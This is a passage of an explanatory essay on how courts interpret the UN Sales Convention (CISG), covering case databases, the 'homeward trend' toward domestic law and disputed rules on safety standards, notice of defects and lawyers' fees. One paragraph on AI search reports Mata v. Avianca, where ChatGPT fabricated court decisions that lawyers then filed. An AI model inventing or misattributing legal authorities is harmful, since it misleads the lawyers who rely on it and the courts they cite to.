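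Both collections lean heavily toward certain countries. *Ar ANO Konvencijas par starptautiskajiem preču pirkuma-pārdevuma līgumiem (CISG) interpretāciju saistītās aktuālās*, a 2018 Latvian article by Ratniece, reports that ten countries had supplied 79.3 percent of the 3,152 rulings in the Pace database as of January 2016, with Germany and China in the lead. Volunteers did most of the reporting and translating for the database. The later Dutch lead may partly reflect ease of access, since Dutch courts publish the full texts of their rulings online for free, which is why Ratniece chose to study them. A country whose courts publish little will appear to have little case law on the Convention, even if its traders often sue each other.

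CLOUT's coverage has improved in this respect. Around 2020, Asia, the Pacific and Eastern Europe together accounted for about a third of all its cases, and Latin America and Africa for about 5 percent. Of the 82 cases added in 2025, 45 percent came from Asia and the Pacific alone, and 13 percent from Latin America and Africa. These shares cover all of UNCITRAL's texts, though, and gaps remain on the Sales Convention. CLOUT's first case from Vietnam, published in late 2025, concerned the New York Convention on arbitral awards.

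Arbitral awards are a separate problem because the parties often agree to keep them confidential. CLOUT includes an award only if a correspondent learns of it, and only in the form the correspondent receives. Alper likewise warns that her figures do not show the true number of arbitration cases. Part of an award can become public when the loser challenges it in court, and she found more such challenges in 2025. But the judgment mostly addresses whether the award should stand, and courts rarely set awards aside, so it may reveal little about how the arbitrators interpreted the Convention. Judges therefore see few of the arbitrators' interpretations, even if these are well reasoned and widely shared among arbitrators.

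### What lawyers bring to court

A collection of foreign rulings helps a judge only if someone consults it, and in most courts the lawyers are expected to do so first. They have to realize that the Convention applies, search for foreign rulings, and decide whether the search is worth the client's money. In a dispute over a few thousand euros, a day of reading foreign judgments could cost the client more than it gains them. If neither side cites a foreign ruling, the judge can search alone, but judges have heavy caseloads and little reason to expect recognition for the extra work.

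Lawyers who do search usually want the full ruling as well as the summary, and CISG-online often has both. Its *New case abstracts* describes how, when UNCITRAL published summaries of nine court cases and an opinion of China's Supreme Court, CISG-online's staff copied each summary to the page where they already kept the ruling and any translation. But Ratniece found that no free database offered translations of the rulings into every language, and thought courts could have legitimate difficulty finding foreign cases. A judge can also copy the citations in an earlier judgment, as the Padova judge seems to have done with the list from Vigevano.

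UNCITRAL publishes a digest to help lawyers make sense of the many rulings they may find on a single article. It arranges the case law by article and reports how courts have ruled on each point. Where courts disagree, as on whether a buyer can report a defect by telephone, the digest sets out the competing views without choosing between them. UNCITRAL is a body of governments and would presumably find it awkward to say that one member's courts were wrong. A judge can use the digest to find a disagreement quickly but not to resolve it, since lawyers on opposite sides of a case can both cite the same page.

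The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars that includes Schwenzer, publishes opinions on disputed points of the Convention, such as how to calculate damages, and states which reading it considers correct. Volunteers and scholars have translated the opinions into languages that the UN does not use, including German, Japanese and Portuguese. No court has to follow the opinions. Their authority rests on the quality of the argument and the reputation of the members, and a judge who thinks scholars should not make law can ignore them.

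It is hard to tell how often courts use the opinions. *Case Law New*, the CISG Advisory Council's running list of decisions that cite them, gave a total of 152 cases from 14 countries in August 2026. That total counts a decision once for each opinion it cites. A 2019 arbitral award about industrial plants appears under four opinions, and a Dutch ruling about blackberry and raspberry plants appears twice under the same opinion, the second time among the American cases. The number of separate decisions is therefore lower than 152.

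The citations are also concentrated in one country and one opinion. About 70 of the 152 entries are Dutch. Opinion 13 accounts for 54 entries, more than 40 of them Dutch. It covers when one side's standard terms become part of a contract, a question that arises all the time in ordinary commercial cases. Most of the other opinions have fewer than ten citations, and several have none. The list does include some important courts, among them the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in its 2019 ruling on electricity meters and Sweden's Supreme Court in 2020.

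Ratniece saw the same habit when she read Dutch rulings from 2016 and 2017. On 12 April 2017 a court in Limburg quoted Opinion 13 in the original English. A week later, a court in the north of the Netherlands interpreted the rules on examining goods and reporting defects without citing the Council's opinion on them or any scholarly work. Ratniece could not see why courts that evidently knew of the Council used only one of its opinions. Dutch lawyers and judges may have picked up Opinion 13 from earlier Dutch judgments and never gone to the Council's website.

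### Machine translation and AI search

AI has reduced the language obstacle more than any other. A judge in São Paulo who has a copy of the Florida judgment can now get a readable Portuguese translation of the full text within minutes, instead of depending on a one-page summary in English or Spanish. UNCITRAL has been slower to benefit. When governments suggested machine translation of some of its documents to save money, they were told that official documents have to go through the UN's own translators. Staff would have to check any machine translation, which would add to their work. That restriction applies to official documents, and courts and lawyers are free to translate a ruling however they like.

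A fluent translation can also mislead a judge. When a party ends a contract after a serious breach, the Convention calls this "avoidance", partly to keep clear of national terms. For a human or machine translator, the most natural equivalent is often a term from the reader's own contract code, which has its own conditions attached. The judge might then think that the foreign court had applied a familiar domestic rule. Checking the translation against the Convention's official text helps if there is one in the judge's language, but there is none in Portuguese.

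AI search tools can reduce the time that makes foreign research too expensive for small cases. They can search by meaning, so a question about chat messages could lead to the Florida case without anyone guessing the article number. Jus Mundi advertises that its AI tool cut one law firm's research time from a full day to two or three hours, according to Daily Jus. The tools still can't find a ruling that no court has published or an award that the parties have kept secret. If most of the available rulings come from ten countries, most of the results will too, and a lawyer may mistake a long list of similar answers for worldwide agreement.

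AI tools can also invent rulings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case concerned the time limit for suing an airline under an international treaty, and at least one of the fake decisions purported to interpret that treaty. The airline's lawyers discovered the fakes when they looked for the cases and could not find them. AI models have improved greatly since then, but a fake foreign ruling would be harder to expose than a fake American one. If the airline's lawyers had failed to find a decision from a district court in Slovakia, they might have assumed that it was not online.

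A subtler error is to attribute an invented holding to a real ruling, which a lawyer can detect only by reading the judgment. Public collections help with both kinds of error. Anyone can look up case 2283, confirm that the Florida court decided it, and compare the summary with what a lawyer or an AI tool has claimed. If a ruling appears in no collection, the judge may have to ask the lawyer who cited it for a copy of the original and a translation that the other side can contest.

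## The homeward trend: how local readings form

The homeward trend is the tendency of national courts to read a treaty as if it repeated their own domestic law. In 1988, the year the Sales Convention took effect, the American law professor John Honnold warned against reading its words as an awkward attempt "to state the domestic rule we know so well". Lookofsky and Flechtner (2005), in *Nominating Manfred Forberich*, draw on Honnold and call the trend quite possibly the most serious threat to a uniform sales law. Franco Ferrari has also written about the trend at length, and NYU Law's *Professor Franco Ferrari publishes a paper in Spanish* defines it by the law in which the interpreter trained. That need not be the law of the place where the hearing is held, so an arbitrator who studied in Munich can read a treaty through German law at a hearing in Singapore.

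*The Application of the CISG in Light of National Law* (Schwenzer, 2010) distinguishes three forms of the homeward trend. Some courts don't apply the Convention where it governs, some apply it but give its articles the meaning of domestic rules, and some allow claims under domestic law alongside it.

### Cases decided without the Convention

A judgment that overlooks the Convention does not mention it, so the first form leaves little evidence. Australia is the usual example. The Convention took effect there on 1 April 1989, and by 2010 only eight Australian cases had applied it, although the country's five largest trading partners had all joined. Many Australian firms exclude the Convention in their contracts, which explains part of the shortfall, but Schwenzer doubts that it explains all of it. Tribunals elsewhere, notably in China, have decided quite a few Convention cases involving Australian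 and New Zealand firms, so such disputes do arise. She thinks it very likely that in many Australian cases neither the lawyers nor the judge realized they were using the wrong law. She also thinks courts worldwide must have made this mistake thousands of times, but that is a guess, since nobody has counted.

Article 6 of the Convention lets buyer and seller exclude it by agreement, and in a 2001 ruling the French supreme court treated arguing a case under French law as such an agreement. The rule spares judges from reopening a case that both sides have argued under the same law, but it treats the lawyers' ignorance of the Convention as the parties' consent to exclude it. Schroeter, in *Empirical Evidence of Courts' and Counsels' Approach to the CISG*, finds that most courts elsewhere want a clear sign that the parties knew of the Convention before accepting that they excluded it. He lists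 the French rulings and a 2008 ruling of Chile's supreme court as exceptions.

The best figures come from the United States. Carolina Arlota and Brian McCall collected 392 published decisions from 1988 to 2020 in which American courts referred to the Convention. According to *New Empirical Study on CISG Litigation* (2024), a review of their article, the judge raised the Convention in about 36 percent of the cases that discussed it, apparently because lawyers on both sides had missed it. The courts applied it in about 76 percent of the cases where the judge raised it, so in more than a quarter of all the cases that discussed the Convention, the right law was applied only because a judge noticed it. The reviewer notes that the 392 decisions exclude those in which nobody mentioned the Convention. Adding them would almost certainly raise the share of cases in which the lawyers missed it.

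### How American courts came to use the Uniform Commercial Code

The second form is easiest to follow in American case law. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute, and its Article 2 governs domestic sales of goods in nearly every state. In *Filanto v. Chilewich* (1992), a federal court in New York remarked that there was "as yet virtually no U.S. case law" on the Convention. Schroeter notes that this was true, since American courts had decided only one earlier case under it, and that the court predicted a change in the same sentence.

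Three years later a federal appeals court repeated the remark without its limits. In *Delchi Carrier, SpA v. Rotorex Corp* (1995), Rotorex, an American company, had agreed to sell 10,800 compressors to Delchi, an Italian maker of air conditioners. Delchi rejected 93 percent of the first shipment because the compressors cooled less and used more power than the sample, then cancelled the contract. Judge Winter wrote that there was "virtually no caselaw under the Convention", omitting the words "as yet" and "U.S.", although the Pace database lists 120 rulings and awards from 1994 alone. He turned first to the Convention's text and general principles, as Article 7 requires. He added that American rulings on the UCC could also "inform a court" where the two texts had matching wording, but warned that they were "not per se applicable".

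The *Delchi* court used this permission sparingly. It found Rotorex liable by reading the Convention's own articles. The Convention did not specify whether to deduct fixed costs, such as rent, from sales revenue when calculating Delchi's lost profits, so the court adopted the formula that most American courts use, which deducts only the costs that vary with output. It could have reached the same answer from Article 74 of the Convention, which awards a sum equal to the loss, because a firm pays its rent whether or not its supplier breaks a contract. The court did reason that a firm bears its fixed costs either way, but it cited only American cases for this point.

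A federal court in Illinois went much further in 2004, in *Raw Materials v. Manfred Forberich*. A German seller had failed to deliver used Russian railroad rail to a Chicago buyer on time, and blamed unexpected ice in the port of St. Petersburg. Article 79 of the Convention governs such excuses. The court quoted *Delchi*, found that section 2-615 of the UCC had similar requirements, and then discussed American cases for several pages without mentioning Article 79 again. Mazzotta (2005) points out that it justified this by citing earlier American courts that had used the UCC. Lookofsky and Flechtner proposed the ruling as the worst on the Convention in 25 years. They accepted that the court may have been right to refuse to decide for the buyer without a trial, but objected that not a word of its analysis would have had to change if the UCC had been the governing law.

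In 2008, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York was still quoting the 1995 sentence from *Delchi* on the lack of case law, in *Hilaturas Miel, S.L. v. Republic of Iraq*. By then CISG-online listed close to 100 American cases, and courts and arbitrators worldwide had produced some 2,000 published rulings since *Filanto*. A Spanish company had sold yarn to Iraq under a UN aid program, but could not get the inspection papers it needed for payment because the inspectors left just before the 2003 war. It argued that Iraq should have offered another way to complete the deal. The court looked at the Convention's rules on substitute goods and fundamental breach, then took its answer on substitute performance from section 2-614 of the UCC. It ruled against the company because the company had offered no reasonable substitute.

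The New York court copied the warning that UCC cases are not automatically applicable, but it did not follow Judge Winter's condition in *Delchi*, which allowed courts to use UCC rulings where the Convention's wording tracks the Code's. The court had just found that the Convention does not address substitute performance, so it had no Convention wording to compare with the Code's.

Courts and arbitrators elsewhere have done similar things with less explanation. Austria's Supreme Court once cited only a commentary on the Austrian commercial code to support a point about sending notices under the Convention. In 1995, an arbitrator in Cairo used Egyptian law to interpret the Convention. According to a Chinese scholar whom Schwenzer quotes, many courts in China listed articles of the Convention and of domestic law together without saying which they were applying.

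German courts show a milder form of the homeward trend. Several scholars praise them for reading the Convention on its own terms, without relying on the German codes. But Schwenzer checked the ten latest German rulings on CISG-online and found that nine cited no case or scholarly work from outside the German-speaking legal systems. The tenth, from Stuttgart, cited one Dutch decision. Judges who rely on German commentaries may still reach a sound international reading if those commentaries report foreign law well, but most of them refer mainly to other German sources.

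### Domestic claims alongside the Convention

In the third form, a court accepts that the Convention governs the sale but lets the buyer bring a domestic claim based on the same facts. American buyers often use negligent misrepresentation, a claim that the seller carelessly gave them false information. Suppose a seller says a machine makes 100 sheets a minute, but it makes only 60. Under the Convention, the buyer must report the fault within a reasonable time and can recover only foreseeable losses. If the buyer sues for negligent misrepresentation instead, American law sets the conditions for the claim.

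Courts that allow this reason that the Convention covers only contractual duties, while misrepresentation belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs. Schwenzer replies that contract and tort overlap heavily here, since hardly any American buyer complains of defective goods without also claiming misrepresentation. She adopts Honnold's test, under which the Convention displaces a domestic rule, whatever its label, if the same facts trigger both. Some American scholars disagree, and the test does restrict buyers who would have had a good claim under domestic law.

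A court can also apply domestic law by defining the Convention's scope narrowly. The Convention leaves the validity of a contract to national law. In a 2008 dispute over locomotives, a Pennsylvania federal court relied on this rule to test a clause limiting the seller's liability against a UCC section that requires such clauses to mention "merchantability", a term the Convention does not use. A foreign seller's clause could therefore comply with the Convention and still fail the test.

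### What causes the trend

Ignorance of the Convention is the best-supported explanation for the homeward trend, mainly because of Arlota and McCall's figures. That evidence concerns lawyers more than judges. Schroeter counted usable replies from 2,227 practicing lawyers across surveys, but found only two surveys that had questioned judges, and those drew too few answers to generalize from.

The effect of legal training is harder to measure, but courts' mistakes tend to follow their own domestic law, which suggests that training matters. Early German rulings on reporting defects followed Germany's strict domestic rules, whereas many common-law courts never asked when the buyer had complained. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. The German courts later changed course, which suggests that judges can overcome their training when someone shows them what it has led them to assume.

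Similar wording makes the mistake easier. In *Forberich*, the court thought that Article 79 and UCC section 2-615 set similar requirements, but the two provisions differ in their effects. A seller excused under section 2-615 has not breached the contract, whereas Article 79 only protects the seller from damages, so the buyer keeps any other remedy. Hayward (2024), in *Fantastic Precedents and Where to Find Them*, finds a comparable error in Australia, where courts equate the Convention's rules on the quality of goods with the terms that Australian statutes imply into domestic sales. The Convention denies a claim to a buyer who "could not have been unaware" of the defect when making the contract, a defense with no equivalent in the Australian statutes.

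Language differences explain only part of the homeward trend. Lazerow (2019), in *Uniform Interpretation of CISG*, gives the example of the French "cause", which most legal dictionaries translate as "consideration" although the two concepts differ. Many judges in continental Europe and Latin America also read legal English poorly, and language may help to explain why German courts cite German sources. But scholars most often criticize the courts of Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which have more of the material in their own language than courts elsewhere. Language also cannot explain why a New York court overlooks a case from Illinois.

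Lawyers' incentives probably matter more. In *Forberich* the buyer's side proposed using UCC cases and the seller's side agreed. Both presumably knew those cases well, and neither had much reason to pay for a search of foreign law that might help the opponent. Small claims also discourage research. Schwenzer looked at the 50 most recent court cases she could find, which mostly involved small and medium-sized firms arguing over goods such as fruit, potatoes and shoes, usually for well under $100,000. Only one claim exceeded $1 million, because firms with large contracts tend to go to arbitration. The lawyers who know the Convention best therefore seldom appear before national judges.

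Workload is a plausible cause of the homeward trend, but there is little evidence for it. Many judges see a Convention case once a year or less, and in some countries they rely on a single domestic database. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges with more time cite more foreign rulings.

The wording of implementing statutes is the least supported explanation for the homeward trend. Hayward reported in a 2025 article that scholars have suggested it as one reason for the Australian record. It cannot be a necessary cause, because American courts apply the Convention directly, without an implementing statute, and have still turned to the UCC.

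### How domestic rulings reinforce one another

Norwegian judges have a practical reason to look abroad because they lack local rulings, but that reason disappears as a country's own case law grows. Once a few domestic rulings exist, a lawyer can find them in the usual database, in a familiar language, and cite them as cases on the Convention even if their reasoning came from domestic law. *Forberich* is an example. Lookofsky and Flechtner hoped that other courts would ignore it or treat it as a mistake to avoid, but three years after they published their criticism, the New York court in the yarn case cited it as one of its authorities for consulting the UCC.

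Legal writing can have the same effect. If German judges rely on German commentaries, and the commentaries report mainly German judgments, each new edition gives the next judge more local material but no additional foreign material. UNCITRAL's digest does not correct this, since it reports the *Delchi* formula without criticizing it.

In common-law countries a local reading can also become compulsory. Hayward gives two Australian examples. In *Castel Electronics v Toshiba Singapore* in 2011, the Full Federal Court equated the Convention's rules on quality with the domestic ones, and the country's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Ten years earlier, Queensland's Court of Appeal had equated Article 74 on damages with the rules in two English cases, *Robinson v Harman* (1848) and *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). Courts below each of them must follow its ruling, and appeal courts elsewhere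 in Australia usually do too unless they think it plainly wrong. Barristers must tell the judge about a binding ruling even if it hurts their client, so a local reading will come up whether or not anyone wants to rely on it.

The scholar Gary Bell has argued that binding precedent does not stop a judge from also looking at foreign cases. Hayward answers that looking is pointless if the judge is not free to be persuaded. He proposes that Article 7 cancels the binding force of local rulings that ignore it, but admits that this idea appears in neither the leading commentaries nor the drafting records. A trial judge who adopted it would run a considerable risk of reversal.

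Judges also see few cases under the Convention, because firms that find it unfamiliar exclude it or go to arbitration. The judges therefore remain unfamiliar with it too. In Arlota and McCall's data, American decisions mentioning the Convention peaked at 38 in 2013 and had fallen to 10 by 2018.

### The case for familiar readings

A few scholars think the trend does some good. Schwenzer lists among them Clayton Gillette and Robert Scott (2005) and Gilles Cuniberti (2006), who suggest that it may keep some parties from opting out of the Convention. A lawyer in Chicago knows the UCC and decades of rulings on it. If American courts read the Convention as they read the UCC, the lawyer can advise a client about it cheaply and has less reason to exclude it. If they read it in an unfamiliar way, the client must pay for research or accept a risk, and the simplest solution is to exclude it. Gillette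 and Scott expected the Convention to lose out in competition with other sales laws.

Cuniberti, in *Is the CISG benefiting anybody?*, raises a broader doubt about the value of uniformity. He studied 181 court decisions and arbitral awards that applied the Convention, and found that the vast majority of buyers and sellers had not addressed the governing law at all, however much money was at stake. Traders who never think about the law before they sign gain nothing at that stage from its uniformity, so on this view local readings would do them little harm. Cross, in *Parol Evidence Under the CISG*, also reconsiders the usual criticism of the trend by examining *MCC-Marble*, an American ruling that scholars admire because the court refused to apply a domestic rule against using earlier negotiations to contradict a written contract.

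These arguments have some force. The same 392 decisions suggest that American firms do avoid the Convention. Where the court ruled on the governing law, a contract clause excluded the Convention in 30 percent of cases and expressly chose it in only 8.5 percent. However, Cuniberti's sample contains only cases in which the Convention applied, so it leaves out the firms that cared enough about the law to exclude it.

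The main reply is that a reading familiar to the Chicago buyer is foreign to the German seller, who signed the contract under what looked like a shared law and would now have to learn the UCC. Neither side can be sure which country's habits will apply until one of them sues. Karton and de Germiny (2009) argue that courts which bring domestic notions into the Convention threaten the predictability it was created to provide. Two firms that want the UCC can already choose it with one sentence in their contract, and then both know what they have agreed to.

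The evidence on opting out also gives the defenders limited support. Hayward cites research by Gustavo Moser showing that differences between courts can lead traders to exclude the Convention. American courts have used the UCC as a guide since at least 1995, and American firms still exclude the Convention far more often than they choose it. They might have excluded it more often if courts had read it strictly on its own terms, but nobody has shown that. Cuniberti's point about small traders is the hardest to answer, though it concerns only what they think about before signing. The Spanish yarn company may never have considered the governing law then, but the choice of rule mattered a great deal after the inspectors had left.

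### Telling a local reading from an open question

Two courts can disagree without either following domestic law. Hayward quotes an example that Ferrari gave at a 2012 conference. The Convention applies to firms with a "place of business" in different countries but does not define the phrase. It could mean any place from which a firm does business, only a place with some stability, or only a stable place whose staff have independent power to make contracts. All three are autonomous interpretations, so a judge could adopt any of them without relying on domestic law.

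Vague standards leave even more room for local readings. *Analysis of the Cultural Homeward Trend in International Sales Law* argues that a term like "reasonable time" depends more on facts, such as trade customs, than on legal rules. If one court allows a buyer of fresh fish two days to complain and another allows a buyer of turbines two months, the goods explain the difference. But if the first court allowed two days because its country's commercial code does so for all goods, that would be a local reading.

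The reasons in a judgment are therefore a better guide than the result. Lookofsky and Flechtner's complaint about *Forberich* can serve as a test for other cases, which is whether the court's reasoning still works when the matching domestic statute replaces every reference to the Convention. The reasoning in *Forberich* does. In *Delchi*, the calculation of lost profits still works, but most of the discussion of liability does not, because it depends on the Convention's own definition of a fundamental breach.

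The test relies on the reasons courts give, and some courts give very few. For those courts, researchers can compare many rulings on similar facts and see whether they cluster around the domestic rule. Similarity alone proves little, because the treaty can also influence domestic law. Austria changed its domestic rule on reporting defects from "without undue delay" to "within reasonable time" to bring it into line with the Convention. An Austrian judge who now gives both texts the same meaning may be reading the domestic statute in light of the treaty.

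## Four disputed rules followed from court to court

On 8 March 1995, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided a dispute over $6,475 worth of mussels. Its judgment dealt with two questions that arise wherever the Sales Convention applies: whether goods must meet the safety rules of the buyer's country, and how soon a buyer must report a defect. Courts abroad largely adopted its answer about safety rules but still disagree about the time for reporting defects. They have also disagreed about whether the winner of a lawsuit can recover lawyers' fees as damages, and whether a judge may consider negotiations that contradict a written contract.

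### Safety rules in the buyer's country

If the contract does not settle the quality of the goods, Article 35 requires them to be fit for their ordinary use and for any particular purpose the buyer made known to the seller. The second requirement does not apply if the buyer did not rely, or could not reasonably rely, on the seller's skill and judgment. The article does not specify whether food that breaks a health rule in the buyer's country is unfit for ordinary use.

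In the *New Zealand mussels case* (1995), a Swiss seller delivered 1,750 kilograms of mussels to a German fish importer. German inspectors found cadmium, a toxic metal, above the level recommended in an official guideline, and the importer refused to pay. The guideline was not a law. Health officials had borrowed their method from the rules on meat, and the German states apparently did not all apply it in the same way. The importer had not mentioned the guideline to the seller.

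The Bundesgerichtshof ordered the importer to pay. It thought a foreign seller could not be required to know rules that are hard to find out, whereas a buyer can be expected to know the conditions at home and to inform the seller. The rules in the buyer's country could matter if the seller's country had the same ones, or if the buyer had pointed them out and could rely on the seller's expertise. The court added that they would "maybe" matter too if the seller knew or should have known them because of the particular circumstances. It listed four facts that might show this: a long business relationship, or a branch, frequent exports or advertising in the buyer's country. It did not decide whether any of them would make a difference, because the importer had alleged none. The judges cited scholarly works, mostly in German but some in French and English, and no foreign rulings.

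Four years later the ruling came up in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Medical Marketing Int'l, Inc. v. Internazionale Medico Scientifica, S.r.l* (1999). An Italian manufacturer had given a company in Baton Rouge the exclusive right to sell its mammography machines. The US Food and Drug Administration seized the machines in 1996, and arbitrators awarded the American company $357,009. The manufacturer objected that the arbitrators had refused to follow the German ruling. The court disagreed, because the arbitrators had considered the ruling carefully and decided that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, the American manufacturing rules.

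The arbitrators, not the court, therefore applied the German test. American judges can overturn an arbitral award only on very narrow grounds, so this court asked only whether the arbitrators had exceeded their powers, for example by manifestly disregarding the law. It also overstated the German ruling, reporting that the Bundesgerichtshof had "held" that a seller who should have known the rules must comply with them. The German judges had introduced this point, which decided the American case, only as a possibility, with the word "maybe".

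New Zealand's judges applied the test in full. The Smallmons, who ran a transport business in Queensland, had bought four used Volvo trucks from a New Zealand dealer for NZ$72,000 each. The trucks had been assembled in Australia and met its design standards, but Queensland refused to register them because they lacked the metal plates that certify compliance. Another operator had registered similar trucks without plates a month earlier. The Smallmons eventually got permits that let them use the trucks within Queensland but not sell them. They sued for about A$342,000.

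In the High Court of New Zealand's *RJ & AM Smallmon v Transport Sales Limited and Anor* (2010), lawyers on both sides cited New Zealand's domestic sales law. Justice French held that Article 7 prohibited this. She named UNCITRAL's digest and the Pace database as the two main sources of foreign rulings, and drew a test from the German and Louisiana cases, a French case about Italian cheese, and two commentaries. She turned the facts that the German court had left undecided into a list of "special circumstances" that could make a seller responsible.

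The Smallmons had never asked about registration, and nothing showed that the dealer knew the Queensland rules, so the question was whether he should have known them. He had advertised in an Australian magazine and already sold seven trucks to Australia. The judge accepted that such facts could be enough, but thought two others outweighed them. The advertisement offered trucks "landed" at an Australian port, and the dealer had referred the Smallmons to Australian specialists for importation and compliance. The Smallmons recovered only A$3,993, for extra cleaning.

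The Court of Appeal agreed and cited Austrian and Spanish rulings as further support (*RJ & AM Smallmon/Transport Sales Limited and Grant Alan Miller*, Unilex, 2011). It gave the advertisement little weight, if any. It also gave little weight to the seven earlier sales because, as far as the dealer knew, those buyers had had no trouble registering their trucks. The judges recognized that the German court had not needed its list of circumstances to decide the mussels case. But they also wrote that the Louisiana court had "essentially adopted" the German reasoning, although the arbitrators had made that decision.

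The Smallmons' lawyer made a serious textual argument on appeal that Article 35 does not mention special circumstances in its rule on ordinary use, and that the article puts the risk on the seller. But he had already accepted Justice French's summary of the foreign cases as accurate, so the court had little reason to test the German rule against the article's wording.

The CLOUT summary of the case, which UNCITRAL (2013) published almost two years after the appeal, states the general rule and the exceptions. It leaves out the advertisement, the seven trucks and the Australian specialists, so it doesn't show how the New Zealand courts applied the test.

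The German rule is still the usual starting point in 2026, and no high court seems to have rejected it. It is still unclear when a seller should have known the buyer's rules. The American company won on this point and the Smallmons lost, which may be justified, because a manufacturer that appoints an exclusive American distributor for medical equipment has more reason to learn the American rules than a used-truck dealer has to learn Queensland's. The Louisiana judgment does not repeat the arbitrators' reasons, so later courts cannot learn from it how much knowledge is enough.

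### How long a buyer may wait to report a defect

Article 38 requires the buyer to examine the goods within as short a period as is practicable. The "reasonable time" for notice under Article 39 starts when the buyer finds the defect or should have found it.

The mussels importer had also complained about the packaging. The goods had arrived by 16 January 1992, and the Bundesgerichtshof thought the importer could easily have looked at the boxes in the working week ending on 24 January. The importer first mentioned the packaging on 3 March, 39 days after 24 January. An earlier fax about the cadmium did not count as notice of the packaging defect, because a buyer has to report each defect separately.

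The court called the complaint late "even if" it were to apply a "very generous" average of about one month, which took account of different national legal traditions. It took the figure from Schwenzer's commentary and noted that other German authors were stricter, but it did not have to choose between them because the complaint was late under any of their approaches. The month that scholars later named the "noble month" therefore entered the court's case law as an assumption for the sake of argument.

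Austria's Supreme Court set its fourteen-day period in October 1998, in a dispute over timber. The period covers both examination and notice, and can be longer or shorter if the circumstances require. In Germany, the one-month period starts only after the time for examination has ended, so the gap between the two countries' rules is wider than the difference between fourteen days and a month.

On 3 November 1999 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled on a case in which equipment for a Swiss paper factory had failed and the cause was not obvious. The court allowed about a week to find an expert, two weeks for the expert's investigation, and then a month for notice, which German judges were by then using as a working rule. A complaint made some seven weeks after the failure was therefore in time.

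Other courts have avoided a standard period. In *Shuttle Packaging v. Tsonakis* (2001), a federal court in Michigan considered a sale of complicated machinery for making plastic gardening pots. The seller had delivered the machinery in installments, and the buyer needed training and repairs. The judge inferred from the Convention's two-year outer limit that a buyer could sometimes need more than a few weeks to give notice.

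The CISG Advisory Council took a similar view in its Opinion 2 of 2004. It said that judges should keep the time for examination separate from the time for notice, and should not treat any fixed period, whether fourteen days or a month, as reasonable in the abstract. They should look at the goods, the defect, the parties' situation and trade customs. In some cases the buyer should give notice on the same day.

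Suppose a retailer receives 500 office chairs with a faulty weld that anyone could see on opening a box, and reports it on day 25. A German court might allow a week for examination and then about a month to give notice, so the retailer would have until roughly day 37. An Austrian court would start from a limit of day 14, so the complaint would be eleven days late unless the retailer could show special circumstances. A court that followed Opinion 2 could decide either way, because chairs do not spoil, which favors the retailer, but the defect was easy to see, which favors the seller.

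The disagreement matters most for ordinary durable goods like these. If the retailer had bought cut flowers, a German court would almost certainly also find 25 days too long. If the goods were a production line with a hidden fault, an Austrian court could allow more than 14 days.

The German and Austrian courts each start from a standard period before they consider the goods, so differences between goods do not explain the gap between the courts. The starting point could decide the case about the chairs.

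The Council's opinion has not removed these standard periods. The CISG Advisory Council lists eight rulings that cite Opinion 2: five Dutch, one Slovak, one Slovenian and one American. None is German or Austrian, although the opinion was aimed at periods like theirs. A trader in 2026 still needs to know which court is likely to hear the case before deciding how quickly to complain. The safest course is to inspect the goods and write to the seller within days.

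### Lawyers' fees as damages

Under Article 74, the injured party can recover the loss that a breach causes, as far as the party in breach could have foreseen it. A seller who has to hire a lawyer to collect an unpaid bill loses money because of the breach, and it is hard to argue that the buyer couldn't have foreseen this. On a literal reading, the seller can therefore recover the lawyer's fees.

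But countries already have their own rules on who pays for a lawsuit. In Germany the loser generally pays the winner's costs, within limits set by law. In the United States, under what is called the American rule, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins.

The conflict was sharpest in *Zapata Hermanos v. Hearthside Baking*, where a Mexican company sued an Illinois bakery over unpaid invoices for cookie tins. The trial judge awarded the company about $550,000 in lawyers' fees under Article 74, on top of the debt. According to Cross, the judge cited *MCC-Marble*, the American ruling on earlier negotiations, for the idea that the Convention called for universality, not "a purely home-town rule".

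In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the award of fees. Judge Posner reasoned that the Convention is about contracts, not procedure, and that the rules on who pays for a lawsuit are procedural. He found it odd that, under the trial judge's reading, a winning claimant could recover fees as a loss caused by the breach, but a winning defendant could not, because there would have been no breach. He also doubted that the United States would have joined the Convention if it had thought it was giving up the American rule. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case.

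Posner's point about winning defendants relies on the Convention's own terms, and a judge in any country could accept it. His point about what the United States would have agreed to is weaker, because every member state could make the same argument about its own favorite rule, and the Convention would change little if courts accepted it. Critics also objected that the court had not dealt with foreign rulings that awarded lawyers' costs. *Analysis of the Cultural Homeward Trend in International Sales Law* cites a 2003 article about the case, *Viva Zapata!*, in which Flechtner and Lookofsky called for a perspective on the Convention "that transcends domestic ideology".

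The foreign rulings conflict with *Zapata* less than they appear to. German and Swiss courts had awarded lawyers' costs under Article 74 mainly for work done before a lawsuit, such as a letter demanding payment. They seldom needed the article for the cost of the lawsuit, because their procedural law already made the loser pay. In *Zapata*, the Chicago court was considering the fees for a full trial. A court could accept both positions by treating a lawyer's letter as an ordinary cost of collecting a debt and leaving trial fees to local procedural law.

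In its Opinion 6 of 2006, the CISG Advisory Council reached much the same result as Posner, but its reasoning depends less on American law. It concluded that a party cannot recover litigation expenses under Article 74, because otherwise only successful claimants would benefit, and the Convention treats buyers and sellers equally. The Council counts 20 citations of Opinion 6, from courts and arbitrators in countries including Canada, China, El Salvador and Slovakia. The opinion covers the whole calculation of damages, though, so the number does not show how many of these tribunals agreed with it about lawyers' fees.

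As of 2026, *Zapata* and Opinion 6 together give a fairly strong answer on the cost of a trial, but the cost of earlier letters is less settled. Even if courts agreed completely on both, traders would not get the same result everywhere. If the Convention leaves the cost of a lawsuit to local procedure, a seller who wins in Germany recovers much of it, while a seller who wins in Chicago usually recovers none. For a small debt, that difference can determine whether it is worth suing.

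### Negotiations that contradict the written contract

Under the American parol evidence rule, a court disregards earlier agreements that contradict a final written contract. If the document is also meant to be complete, the court will not add terms to it. Despite its name, the rule is part of contract law, not the law of evidence, so the Convention can displace it. To determine what a party intended, Article 8 provides that "due consideration is to be given to all relevant circumstances", expressly including the negotiations.

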